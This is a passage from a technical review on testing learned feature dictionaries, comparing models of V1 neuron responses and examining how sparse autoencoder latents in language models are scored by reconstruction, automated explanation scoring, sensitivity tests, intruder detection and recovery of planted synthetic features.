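One of Cadena and colleagues' models has 25,601 fitted numbers per neuron, far more than the 7,250 images in the experiment. Penalties on the weights keep most of them near zero, and removing the penalties lowered that model's score from 0.52 to 0.33. The score therefore depends on the fitting method as well as the features.

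A high score shows that some weighted combination of the features predicts the neuron's held-out responses. This is evidence that the features contain the right information, but it doesn't show that any single feature corresponds to anything in the brain. The score can also be high when many of the features are irrelevant, because the regression can give them little or no weight.

Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, compared the predictions of sparse coding with the changes in receptive fields that physiologists had found in animals reared with abnormal visual input. Because they did not fit the theory to the neurons, regression weights could not compensate for a wrong prediction. A successful prediction is therefore stronger evidence for the learning principle than one from a fitted model, although it concerns populations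 of receptive fields rather than the responses of individual cells.

Predicting an individual cell's responses always requires some fitting, at least to find where its receptive field lies and how strongly it fires. A strict test of a dictionary would use one element for each cell and fit only a few such parameters. The studies below all allow much more fitting than that.

### Sparse coding against Gabor features

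Güçlü and van Gerven (2014), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning Improves Prediction of Human Brain Activity*, tested a learned dictionary on existing brain scans of two people. The scans measure changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. The researchers learned 625 filters from patches of photographs. A second layer of 625 units then pooled the squared outputs of neighbouring filters, which made its responses less sensitive to the exact position of an edge. Applying both layers to all 16 patches of an image gave 10,000 features. The comparison model had 10,921 features built from hand-designed Gabor functions. For each voxel, they fitted a regression to the responses to 1,750 photographs and tested it on 120 others.

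In V1, the learned features explained more than 10% of the variance in 28% of voxels, and the Gabor features did so in 24%. Among the voxels that passed this threshold for each set of features, the average variance explained was also 28% for the learned features and 24% for the Gabor features. Güçlü and van Gerven then used the predictions to identify which of 9,264 images a person had seen. They were right 61% of the time with the learned features and 49% with the Gabor features, while guessing would succeed about once in 10,000 attempts.

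Only part of this advantage comes from the filters. The two models also pooled their filters differently. When Güçlü and van Gerven gave both models the same simple nonlinearity instead, the learned filters still predicted responses better, but by a smaller margin. With no nonlinearity, both models explained less than 10% of the variance on average. The choice of dictionary could hardly have mattered then, because a weighted sum of linear filters is itself a linear filter.

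Wu, Rockwell and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization*, using single neurons in two macaques. The monkeys saw 9,500 black-and-white patterns, such as bars, curves, corners and crosses. For each neuron, the researchers trained a small network whose first layer contained 24 fixed filters. In the first monkey, the average correlation was 0.453 with sparse-coding filters and 0.377 with Gabor filters. A network that learned its own first layer reached 0.448, not significantly different from the sparse-coding result.

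Sparse coding improved predictions most for neurons that an earlier study had classified as preferring complex patterns. The theory would suggest this, because a sparse code with more elements than it strictly needs can include corners and curves as well as edges. For these neurons, the correlations were 0.408 with sparse-coding filters and 0.319 with Gabor filters, compared with 0.424 and 0.389 for neurons that responded well to plain bars or edges. This pattern is more persuasive than the overall average, because a generally more flexible set of filters would not necessarily help complex-pattern neurons more.

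### Deep network features

Cadena and colleagues recorded from V1 in two awake macaques while showing them 1,450 photographs and four synthetic textures made from each. They held out 20% of the data and compared four models. One took its features from VGG-19, a deep network that other researchers had trained to name the objects in photographs.

| Model | Origin of the features | Numbers fitted per neuron | Explainable variance predicted |
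|---|---|---|---|
| Linear filter and nonlinearity | Pixels | 1,601 | 16.3% |
| Gabor filter bank | Designed by hand | 5,545 | 45.6% |
| Three-layer network | Learned from the neurons | 867, plus a shared core | 49.8% |
| VGG-19, fifth layer | Learned from object recognition | 25,601 | 51.6% |

The linear model in the first row makes the same assumption as reverse correlation. Its average score includes complex cells, which a single linear filter describes badly because they respond to an edge regardless of its position. The score would presumably be higher for simple cells alone. Even so, a dictionary could match the receptive-field maps perfectly and still fail to capture most of V1's response to photographs.

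Cadena and colleagues concluded that modeling V1 requires several nonlinear stages, and that features learned for object recognition explain its responses better than any earlier filter bank. The data support the first conclusion well. The second needs more caution if "explain" means more than "predict", because a network trained directly on the neurons' responses predicted them almost as well as the one trained to recognize objects. Their similar scores therefore don't show which features the brain uses, and both networks left about half the explainable variance unpredicted.

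Cadena and colleagues did not include sparse coding in their comparison. They wrote that nobody had yet turned it into a model that could predict the responses of V1 neurons to natural images, and suggested doing so as future work.

### Models of whole populations

Since then, researchers have trained much larger models on recordings from mice, often called digital twins because they contain a simulated counterpart of every recorded neuron. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a shared core network on about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching natural videos. They froze the core and fitted only the rest of the model to new mice. The median correlation, divided by its estimated ceiling, passed 0.65 with less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse, while models trained on that mouse alone needed more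 than an hour.

They also tested the models on static photographs, moving dots, flashing dots, noise patterns and drifting Gabor patterns, although every part of the models had trained only on natural videos. For drifting Gabor patterns, the median normalised correlation passed 0.55 after 16 minutes of video from the new mouse. These stimuli are a harder test than more held-out videos, because natural videos share many regularities that a model can exploit without computing what the neurons compute.

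Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMouse*, used recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. Accuracy kept improving with more data but hardly improved as the model grew beyond 80 million parameters. On a public benchmark from 2023, their model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with single responses, compared with 0.29 for the winner of the original competition. Neither figure is corrected for noise, so both look much lower than those of Wang and colleagues. Willeke and colleagues acknowledge that such large networks are hard to interpret, which limits what biologists can learn from them.

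### Stimuli synthesised from a model

Researchers can also use a digital twin to design images for a particular neuron. Starting from any image, they calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the predicted response, shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeat. Then they show the result to the animal and check whether the real neuron responds as predicted. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* uses this method. The researchers recorded the responses of mouse V1 neurons to 5,100 images, fitted a model, synthesised new images from it and showed these to the same neurons. The paper describes receptive fields in which one part requires a fixed pattern and another tolerates many variants.

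Testing a model on images optimised against it can expose errors that ordinary held-out images miss. If the model is wrongly sensitive to some unusual pattern, photographs may never contain enough of that pattern to lower its score. An optimised image probably will contain it, and the real neuron will not respond.

Many studies don't go back to the animal to test their model's predictions. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* acknowledges that its conclusions rest heavily on predicted responses. It defends them partly by noting that earlier experiments confirmed model-derived stimuli in living animals. That is a reasonable argument for trusting this kind of model in general, but it doesn't confirm the new predictions.

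### Equal predictions from different variables

Even a model that predicted every response perfectly could have the wrong internal variables. In a standard model of a complex cell, two simple cells apply Gabor filters that differ by a quarter of a cycle in phase, and the complex cell adds the squares of their outputs, $a$ and $b$. Now replace the two filters with

$$a' = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b' = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

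For every possible image, including any that an experimenter could synthesise, $a'^2 + b'^2 = a^2 + b^2$, so the two models predict the same response. Recordings from the complex cell alone can never show which pair of filters feeds it, so an experimenter would have to record from the simple cells.

Real models show similar ambiguity. Wu and colleagues drew twenty random sets of 24 filters from 35 sparse-coding filters, and the sets' average correlations differed very little (mean 0.445, standard deviation 0.008), so a good score didn't depend on having one particular set. They also simulated neurons from known filters. An ordinary network predicted these neurons well, but its first-layer filters were too noisy to interpret.

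A fitted number can also mean something other than its name suggests. In the digital twin behind *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, each neuron has a fitted location from which it reads the core's features. These locations tend to be closer to the centre of the monitor than the receptive fields measured in the animal by reverse correlation. But when the researchers applied reverse correlation to the twin's responses, the receptive fields were in nearly the same places as the animal's. The researchers suggest that the shift could be a bias in the model's design, or that the fitted location could be the more realistic measure.

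In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight digital twins, differing only in the part that processes the image, on the same recordings from three freely moving mice. Two of the twins predicted the neurons about equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. The researchers then froze the twins and trained a linear classifier on each one's internal features to sort gratings into eight orientations. Its accuracy was 77.6% for one of the two twins and 61.4% for the other (chance is 12.5%). The lower figure varied by about 9 percentage points between training runs, so the true gap may be smaller. Across all eight twins, better prediction went with better orientation readout (a correlation of 0.79). Predictive accuracy thus seems to be informative about a model's internal features without determining them, although eight models are few for estimating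 how informative it is.

### Held-out reconstruction of activations

For an activation dictionary, the nearest counterpart is to run the language model on new text and measure how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. In one respect this measurement is cleaner than any in neuroscience, because the same text produces the same activations every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so the noise ceiling is 100%. If explained variance is 0.9, the missing tenth is due to the dictionary rather than to noise.

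But this test is much less independent than a comparison with V1, because an SAE is trained on activations and then tested on more activations of the same kind. Testing on held-out text shows only that the SAE has not memorised its training data, which is rarely a serious worry. For example, the largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained had about 134 million weights, while its training data contained about 4 trillion numbers.

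Many dictionaries can also achieve the same reconstruction. If $D$ is the matrix of decoder directions and $\mathbf{f}$ the vector of latent activities, then for any invertible matrix $R$

$$D\mathbf{f} = (DR)(R^{-1}\mathbf{f}).$$

The directions in $DR$, with the activities $R^{-1}\mathbf{f}$, give exactly the same result. For instance, the activation $(3,1)$ is 3 times $(1,0)$ plus 1 times $(0,1)$. It is also 2.83 times $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ plus 1.41 times $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. Reconstruction gives no reason to prefer one pair of directions to the other.

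Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, because the activities in $R^{-1}\mathbf{f}$ are usually not sparse, but it can also favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose a network represents an object's colour (red or blue) and shape (circle or square) along four perpendicular directions of length 1. One dictionary has a latent for each of these four features. Another has a latent for each combination: red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square. Both have four latents and reconstruct every activation perfectly, on both training and held-out data. For each object, the first dictionary uses two active latents whose activities sum to 2, while the second uses one with an activity of about 1.41. An SAE's usual penalty keeps this sum low, so training would favour the combinations, even if the rest of the network uses colour and shape separately.

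Holding all blue squares out of the training data could separate these two dictionaries. The second dictionary would then lack a latent for blue squares. Because latents can't be negative, its closest reconstruction of a blue square would be half a blue circle plus half a red square, which leaves half of the activation's squared length unexplained. The first dictionary would still reconstruct it perfectly. This resembles Wang and colleagues' test on new kinds of stimuli, and it is a harder test than holding out a random sample of text, which mostly repeats the combinations in the training data. But if the training data contain every combination, the activations of this layer can't show which dictionary is right, and researchers have to change a feature and see how the rest of the network responds.

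## Scoring features by explanations that a language model writes

Reconstruction can't show whether a dictionary's latents make sense to a person. A dictionary can have millions of latents, too many for people to read the text on which each one fires. Researchers therefore ask one language model to write an explanation of each latent and another to test it. The automated interpretability score measures how well the second model uses the explanation to predict when the latent fires.

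Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method for single neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). OpenAI released explanations that its model GPT-4 wrote for all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2 XL. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted the method to SAE latents and made the scoring much cheaper in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), these two systems dominate current practice.

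### From firing text to a score

Paulo and colleagues first ran the model under study on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent fired. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% per layer never fired on this text, so the pipeline could not explain them. On text closer to the SAE's training data, the share was 1%.

For each remaining latent, an explainer model received 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed, and wrote a short description. A scorer model then used the description to judge other excerpts. In the main tests, the latent fired on 100 of these and did not fire on another 100. The firing excerpts came in equal numbers from ten bands of activation strength, so weak firings counted as much as strong ones.

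The scorer's task can take several forms. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues used, the scorer predicts how strongly the unit fires on every token. If $a_t$ is the true activation on token $t$ and $s_t$ the predicted one, the score is their correlation over all tokens in the test:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}.$$

An explanation scores higher in simulation when it helps predict which tokens the unit fires on and which of them it fires on more strongly. The test text usually mixes excerpts where the unit fires most strongly with random ones, because random text alone would contain almost no firings.

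In detection, the scorer reads whole excerpts and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in each. This rewards an explanation for identifying the right kind of text, even if the scorer couldn't tell which word the latent fires on. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit the explanation. This rewards a correct description of the tokens, even if it leaves out the context in which they must appear. For both tasks, the score is the share of correct answers on a test where the latent fires in half of the excerpts.

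The same explanation can score well on one task and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent whose explanation mentions verbs that link a subject to additional information. The explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised a marked "is" as such a verb, but only 0.43 on detection, because so much text contains linking verbs. The explanation of another latent, which fires on web addresses containing queries, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to predict which parts of the address activated the latent.

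Simulation is also expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with the open model Llama 3.1 70B would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and between $3,600 and $18,700 for simulation.

### One latent worked through

The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation of this latent might be too broad ("the word *stop*") or too narrow ("*stop* after *don't*").

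Suppose a simulation test has 100 tokens. The word "stop" appears five times, three times after "don't" and twice after "won't", and the latent fires equally strongly on those five tokens and on no others. The broad explanation matches all five, for a correlation of 1, while the narrow one matches three, for a correlation of 0.77. In a detection test with 100 silent excerpts and 100 firing ones in the same proportions, the broad explanation scores 100%. The narrow one matches 60 of the firing excerpts and none of the silent ones, so it scores 80%. Fuzzing gives the same scores if the marks in silent excerpts fall on random words.

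All three tests score the broad explanation higher, but on ordinary text the order might reverse. Suppose nine in ten uses of "stop" follow some other word. Then only a tenth of the firings the broad explanation predicts are correct, while all of those the narrow one predicts are. For a rare event that either happens or doesn't, the correlation is roughly the square root of the product of the share of predicted firings that are correct and the share of actual firings that are predicted. The correlation is about $\sqrt{0.1 \times 1} = 0.32$ for the broad explanation and $\sqrt{1 \times 0.6} = 0.77$ for the narrow one, so the narrow one scores higher.

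The tests miss this because a random silent excerpt almost never contains "stop". Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest taking silent excerpts from text that activates similar latents, which would be harder to tell apart from the active ones.

Explanations can also be too narrow. When Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer only the strongest firings of one latent, it described buffers, things that separate or protect. Given examples from the whole range of firing strengths, it wrote a description that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader description raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93 and the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95.

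### False alarms and rare latents

A balanced test also doesn't reflect how rarely latents fire. Suppose a scorer predicts that a latent fires on 90% of the excerpts where it does (the hit rate) and on 10% of those where it doesn't (the false-alarm rate). On a balanced test, 90% of all the scorer's answers are right, and so are 90% of its predictions that the latent fires.

Now suppose that the latent fires on one sequence in 10,000, which is realistic, since Paulo and colleagues put the share of firing contexts below 0.01%. Among a million sequences, it fires on 100 and the scorer finds 90 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 10% of the other 999,900, which is 99,990 sequences. Only 90 of its 100,080 positive predictions are right, or 0.09%. In general, with hit rate $h$, false-alarm rate $f$ and firing rate $\pi$, the share of positive predictions that are right is

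$$\frac{h\pi}{h\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

For half of the positive predictions to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000. A test with 100 silent excerpts can't measure a rate that low. If a scorer made no false alarms on them, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, only about 0.3% of its positive predictions would be right, even if it never missed a firing.

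How much this matters depends on how someone uses the explanation. A person who sees the latent fire and looks up its description can rely on the 90% hit rate, at least for text like the test's, but the description gives very little reason to assume that the latent will fire on all matching text. The false alarms in this calculation, though, may be text that the scorer wrongly judged to match the description, or matching text on which the latent didn't fire.

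### Testing neurons on text written to match

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues separated these two sources by having a language model write sentences that contained what an explanation described. They tested 300 GPT-2 XL neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8, sampled from the best-explained 0.6%. The neurons fired on an average of 64% of the matching sentences, and the explanations covered only 50% of the text on which the neurons fired. Huang and colleagues call these figures precision and recall, respectively.

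They counted any activation above zero as firing, which is a strict standard. Even so, the real pairs had a combined precision and recall of 0.56, compared with 0.00 for explanations paired with random neurons. The explanations therefore contained real information, though much less than a score of 0.8 suggests. Among these neurons, higher simulation scores did not go with better precision and recall (the correlation was $-0.1$). This is partly to be expected because all 300 had similarly high scores.

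Huang and colleagues explain how such high scores can arise. A neuron might fire only on "2000" but have the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". Its simulation test uses ten excerpts, five with the strongest firings and five chosen at random. Only a random excerpt containing "2001" could expose the error. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5%, so the wrong explanation would almost always get a perfect score.

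They also tested whether the neurons affected what the model did. For instance, they gave the model a prompt asking for the year after 2023, replaced a neuron's activation with its value for the same prompt about the year 2000, and checked whether the answer became 2001. Groups of neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answers about as often as random groups, except for numbers. Groups whose activations tracked the relevant words did much better, which shows that the tasks could detect an effect and that the wrong neurons had been chosen using the explanations. These results concern neurons, which SAEs are meant to improve on, but SAE researchers adopted the same scoring method.

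### Sensitivity

Researchers define an SAE latent's sensitivity as the share of text matching its explanation on which it fires. One way to estimate it is to write test sentences from the explanation, as Huang and colleagues did. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses a version of this method, comparing activations on five texts that fit the explanation with those on five that don't. A poor result could still come from a flawed explanation rather than a flawed latent.

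Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoid this ambiguity in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by leaving out the explanation. They showed a language model 15 excerpts on which a latent fired, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured the latent's sensitivity as the fraction of these that made it fire. In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, most of the latents tested had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. A latent can therefore have a high interpretability score and still fail to fire on most of the text it appears to describe.

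People who did not know where each text came from checked whether the new texts were similar to the originals. They rated 79% of the new texts on which a latent had failed to fire as indistinguishable from its original excerpts, compared with 83% of real excerpts on which it had fired. The failures were therefore mostly due to the latents rather than to dissimilar texts.

The 82 latents are only 6% of the high scorers, but Tian and colleagues could test only about a fifth of the latents they sampled. They excluded latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 excerpts from 2 million tokens, and those that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was shortened. The share could be higher or lower among the excluded latents.

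Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied rarer latents by paraphrasing text. They used SAEs that keep only the $k$ most active latents on each input. When they raised $k$ from 32 to 128, the average sensitivity of rare latents fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, although reconstruction improved. Rare latents tend to fire just above the cutoff, where a slight change of wording can let another latent displace them. Of the firings nearest the cutoff, 94% disappeared after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

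Some of these losses may be legitimate, because a latent that tracks a particular word should stop firing when that word is gone. In this study, "rare" means active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, so a latent that fires once in 10,000 inputs would fall below that range.

The two studies got different results for the effect of dictionary size. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in wider dictionaries across seven SAE designs, while the 2026 experiments, which varied width and $k$ separately, showed almost no effect of width. But the largest dictionary in those experiments had 12,288 latents, so width could still matter at the sizes Tian and colleagues tested.

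### Explanations that change with the text

An explanation can also depend on which text the researcher collects. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences were about events and began with a date. In novels, they were about people taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

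Two annotators read the ten sentences that most activated each neuron in a sample, mixed with random sets of sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random ones. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Random directions in BERT's activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of sets, so finding a pattern is weak evidence that the network uses the direction.

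Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that the four collections occupy different regions of the activation space, and that similar sentences lie close together within each. The sentences farthest along almost any direction would then resemble one another within a collection but differ between collections. A pipeline that took its explanation and its test excerpts from the same collection could have given good scores to three incompatible explanations of neuron 221.

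SAE latents may be less affected by this, because they are inactive on most text, while a BERT neuron's activation can be used to rank every sentence. Paulo and colleagues got similar median detection scores, 0.74 and 0.76, from two large text collections. But two explanations of the same latent can each score well on the collection they were written from and still be inconsistent with each other. A stronger test would be to write the explanation from one collection and score it on another.

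### Scores that need no explanation

Researchers can build test items in a way that reveals the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. The excerpts for 500 latents of GPT-2 small were usually centered on the token where the latent fired most strongly. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the explanation, was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had scored the same items.

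The website had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. If the marks in silent excerpts had been in random positions, the rule would have scored only 88%. Another rule, which used only the number of marks and so did not depend on their positions, scored 96.9%. Chen also found that the current version of Paulo and colleagues' software shows the explainer 10 of the 50 excerpts later used to test each latent, so the test text was not entirely new.

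This evidence shows that a score of 0.84 means little until someone compares it with the score a rule could achieve without the explanation. It doesn't prove that the scorers relied on the middle-token rule, which they rarely followed in the few items where it gave the wrong answer. It also doesn't show that the shortcut changed which latents ranked highest.

A simple control is to score a latent using another latent's explanation. If the score hardly drops, the scorer was relying on something other than the explanation. Paulo and colleagues' median fuzzing score was 0.76 with the right explanations and 0.51, about chance, with random ones. Chen built new test excerpts in which the strongest firing could be anywhere, and a commercial scoring model still reached a correlation of 0.33 with the right explanations, compared with 0.01 with shuffled ones. Scorers can therefore use explanations,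 and the difference between the scores with right and wrong explanations is a better measure of this than either score alone.

### Human raters and the odd one out

Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human judgement. People rated how well 81 explanations fitted 700 excerpts. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. This supports using a language model as the judge, but the people were judging the same written explanations, so they would rate a bad explanation badly even if the latent had a clear meaning.

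*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) scores latents without using explanations. In its intruder detection task, the judge sees four excerpts on which a latent fires and one on which it doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. The four firing excerpts all come from the same band of activation strength. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents of a small language model and were right 65% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

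The latents that were easy for the human raters were largely also easy for the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The latents tended to be harder for the model than for people, so it was probably not exploiting patterns that people can't see. However, the human sample is small, and the raters had designed the task.

Intruder detection can also test whether a latent means the same thing when it fires weakly. Paulo and Belrose used five excerpts that all activated the latent, one of them from a different band of activation strength. When four excerpts came from the strongest band and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. If the latent marked only the presence of one concept, the model should have done no better than guessing, which would succeed 20% of the time. An explanation based on the strongest firings, like the one about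 buffers, may therefore describe only part of what a latent does.

### Interpreting low and high scores

A low score may come from a poor explanation, a poor judge or a latent that makes no sense. A researcher can separate these causes by changing one part of the pipeline at a time.

A low score can result from a poor explanation, and rewriting the explanation can raise it. For one latent, Paulo and colleagues obtained a vague explanation about prepositions and articles when it was written from the whole range of firings, and it scored 0.54 on detection. An explanation of the same latent written from its strongest firings identified food and leftovers and scored 0.89. OpenAI likewise found that average scores rose with more capable explainers and when GPT-4 revised its explanations against counterexamples. Ambiguous wording is also a problem. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL explanations contain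 the phrase "related to", and Huang, Geiger and colleagues point out that pizza "and related food items" might mean pizza ingredients or all Italian food.

If better explanations don't help, the problem may be the judge. On the same 56 latents, people found the intruder 65% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B found it 27% of the time, so a researcher relying on that model would have dismissed many latents that people could understand.

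If capable judges also fail when they see the actual excerpts on which a latent fires, the latent may be unintelligible, at least from short excerpts. It could depend on text more than 32 tokens away, or be easier to understand from its effect on the output. For example, one latent makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6.

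With suitable controls, a high score shows that a short description of the input predicts when the latent fires, on text like the test's. The latent may still not fire on all the text described, and the network may not use it. Heap and colleagues often obtained similar scores from networks with random weights. A high score also doesn't show that a dictionary splits the network's representation into the right features. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, "red circles" is a short and perfectly accurate explanation, so a dictionary with a latent for each combination of colour and shape would score perfectly, as would one with separate latents for colours and shapes.

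## Recovering features planted in synthetic data

Written explanations can't settle whether a network represents colour and shape separately or has a feature for each combination, because nobody knows the network's true features. With synthetic data, researchers know the true features because they choose them. They build artificial activations from those features, train a dictionary on the activations alone, and check whether it contains the features they chose. Olshausen and Field tested their algorithm this way on artificial images. Recent tests pack thousands of features into far fewer dimensions to imitate superposition.

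### How the test works

The researcher starts by choosing a direction for each feature, usually at random. For every artificial activation, a random process decides which features are active and how strongly, and the activation is their weighted sum:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\,c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i .$$

Here $\mathbf{f}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. The SAE trains on many such activations but never receives the directions, the strengths or the list of active features.

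Suppose three features in two dimensions have the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. If the first is active with strength 2 and the third with strength 1, the activation is $(2.6, 0.8)$. But the first two features, with strengths 2.6 and 0.8, would give the same activation. One activation therefore isn't enough to determine which features produced it, and the SAE has to rely on patterns across many activations.

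### When the data determine the features

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, gave conditions under which noiseless data determine the planted features, when each point combines at most $k$ of them. Different combinations of $k$ or fewer features must always give different points, and the data must contain enough varied examples of the possible combinations. Then any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data perfectly, using at most $k$ elements per point, must contain the planted features up to order and scale. Order and scale remain undetermined because reordering the features, or doubling a feature's direction vector and halving its strength, leaves the data unchanged.

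The three directions above fail the first requirement when $k$ is 2, but random directions meet it if there are at least $2k$ dimensions. So 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions meet it, even with 20 active at once. The other requirements are much harder to meet. There are about $5\times10^{51}$ ways to choose 20 features from 3,200, so no dataset can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. An SAE that explains 70% of the variance falls well short of perfect reconstruction, so the theorem gives no guarantee about its latents.

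Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proved that data can determine the features even if some combinations never appear and the number of features is unknown. The features are determined up to order, scale and splitting, so another dictionary may divide one feature among several latents. The proof requires each activation to contain only a few features, which must be reasonably strong when present and have nearly perpendicular directions. Any two features must also rarely occur together. Of the activations that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature must be far below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features.

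The earlier example of coloured shapes fails this test because half of all red objects are circles, and the limit for four features is $1/\sqrt{4}$, or 50%. Chen and colleagues simulated 256 features in 48 dimensions, where the limit is about 6%, and found that recovery dropped sharply as the overlap approached the limit.

Even if there is only one right answer, training may not find it. Chen and colleagues also designed a training method that adjusts each latent's offset until the latent fires on a chosen share of the data. They proved that a simplified version recovers all the features if, among other conditions, the directions are random, the features are about equally common and the SAE is wide enough. If each activation contains three equally strong features and latents fire on 1% of the data, their formula for the required width gives about a million latents per feature, although simulations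 succeeded with about three. They explain that their proof treats latents as learning independently. In practice, once one latent has learned a feature, that feature contributes little to the remaining error, so other latents learn something else.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concluded more pessimistically in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs generally can't recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, two features point in opposite directions and are active with strengths 1.0 and 0.8. Only the difference appears in the activation, so the SAE gives the stronger feature a value of 0.2 and misses the weaker one.

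The SAE's directions are exactly right in this example, and only the activities are wrong. No method could correct them from that activation alone, because the stronger feature by itself, at strength 0.2, would produce the same activation. The two papers are therefore compatible. Chen and colleagues prove that training can find the directions when they are nearly perpendicular, while Cui and colleagues also require the activities to be right and allow directions that cancel.

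### Scores for recovery

The simplest score takes each planted feature and finds the latent whose decoder direction is closest to it:

$$R(\mathbf{f}_i) = \max_j \cos(\mathbf{f}_i,\mathbf{d}_j).$$

A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Researchers either average this score over all features or count the features above a threshold such as 0.8. That threshold is fairly lenient, because a latent with a cosine of 0.8 has 36% of its squared length perpendicular to the feature.

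One latent can also count as the nearest match for several features. Suppose there are two perpendicular features, and the dictionary has one latent halfway between them and another perpendicular to both. Each feature has a nearest cosine of 0.71, although the dictionary has blended the two. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, instead match latents and features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total. With $L$ latents and $N$ features, their mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is

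$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{\text{pairs}} |\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{f}_i| ,$$

where all directions have length 1. Despite the name, this is an average cosine. In the example, only one feature can have the blended latent, so the MCC is 0.35.

The MCC doesn't penalise a small dictionary for the features it leaves out. If there are four times as many features as latents, a dictionary can score a perfect 1 while missing three quarters of the features.

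A latent with the right direction can still fire at the wrong times, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also score firing. They pair each latent with the planted feature closest to it in direction. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall $R$ is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

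If a feature occurs 100 times and its latent fires on 90 of those occasions and 60 others, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.72.

#### The chance level

Random directions don't score zero. In $D$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{D}$, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions. But the nearest-cosine score takes the best of many. The probability that $N$ random directions all have a cosine of at most $x$ with a given feature, ignoring signs, is

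$$P(\max \le x) = \big[F_D(x^2)\big]^{N},$$

where $F_D$ is the cumulative distribution of the squared cosine, a beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(D-1)/2$. For 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, the average nearest cosine comes out at about 0.35. A dictionary that had learned nothing would get this score.

The chance level depends heavily on the number of dimensions. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions it is about 0.15, so an average cosine of 0.3 would be twice the chance level there but below chance in the smaller space. Counting the features above 0.8 largely avoids this problem, because random directions almost never come that close in either space.

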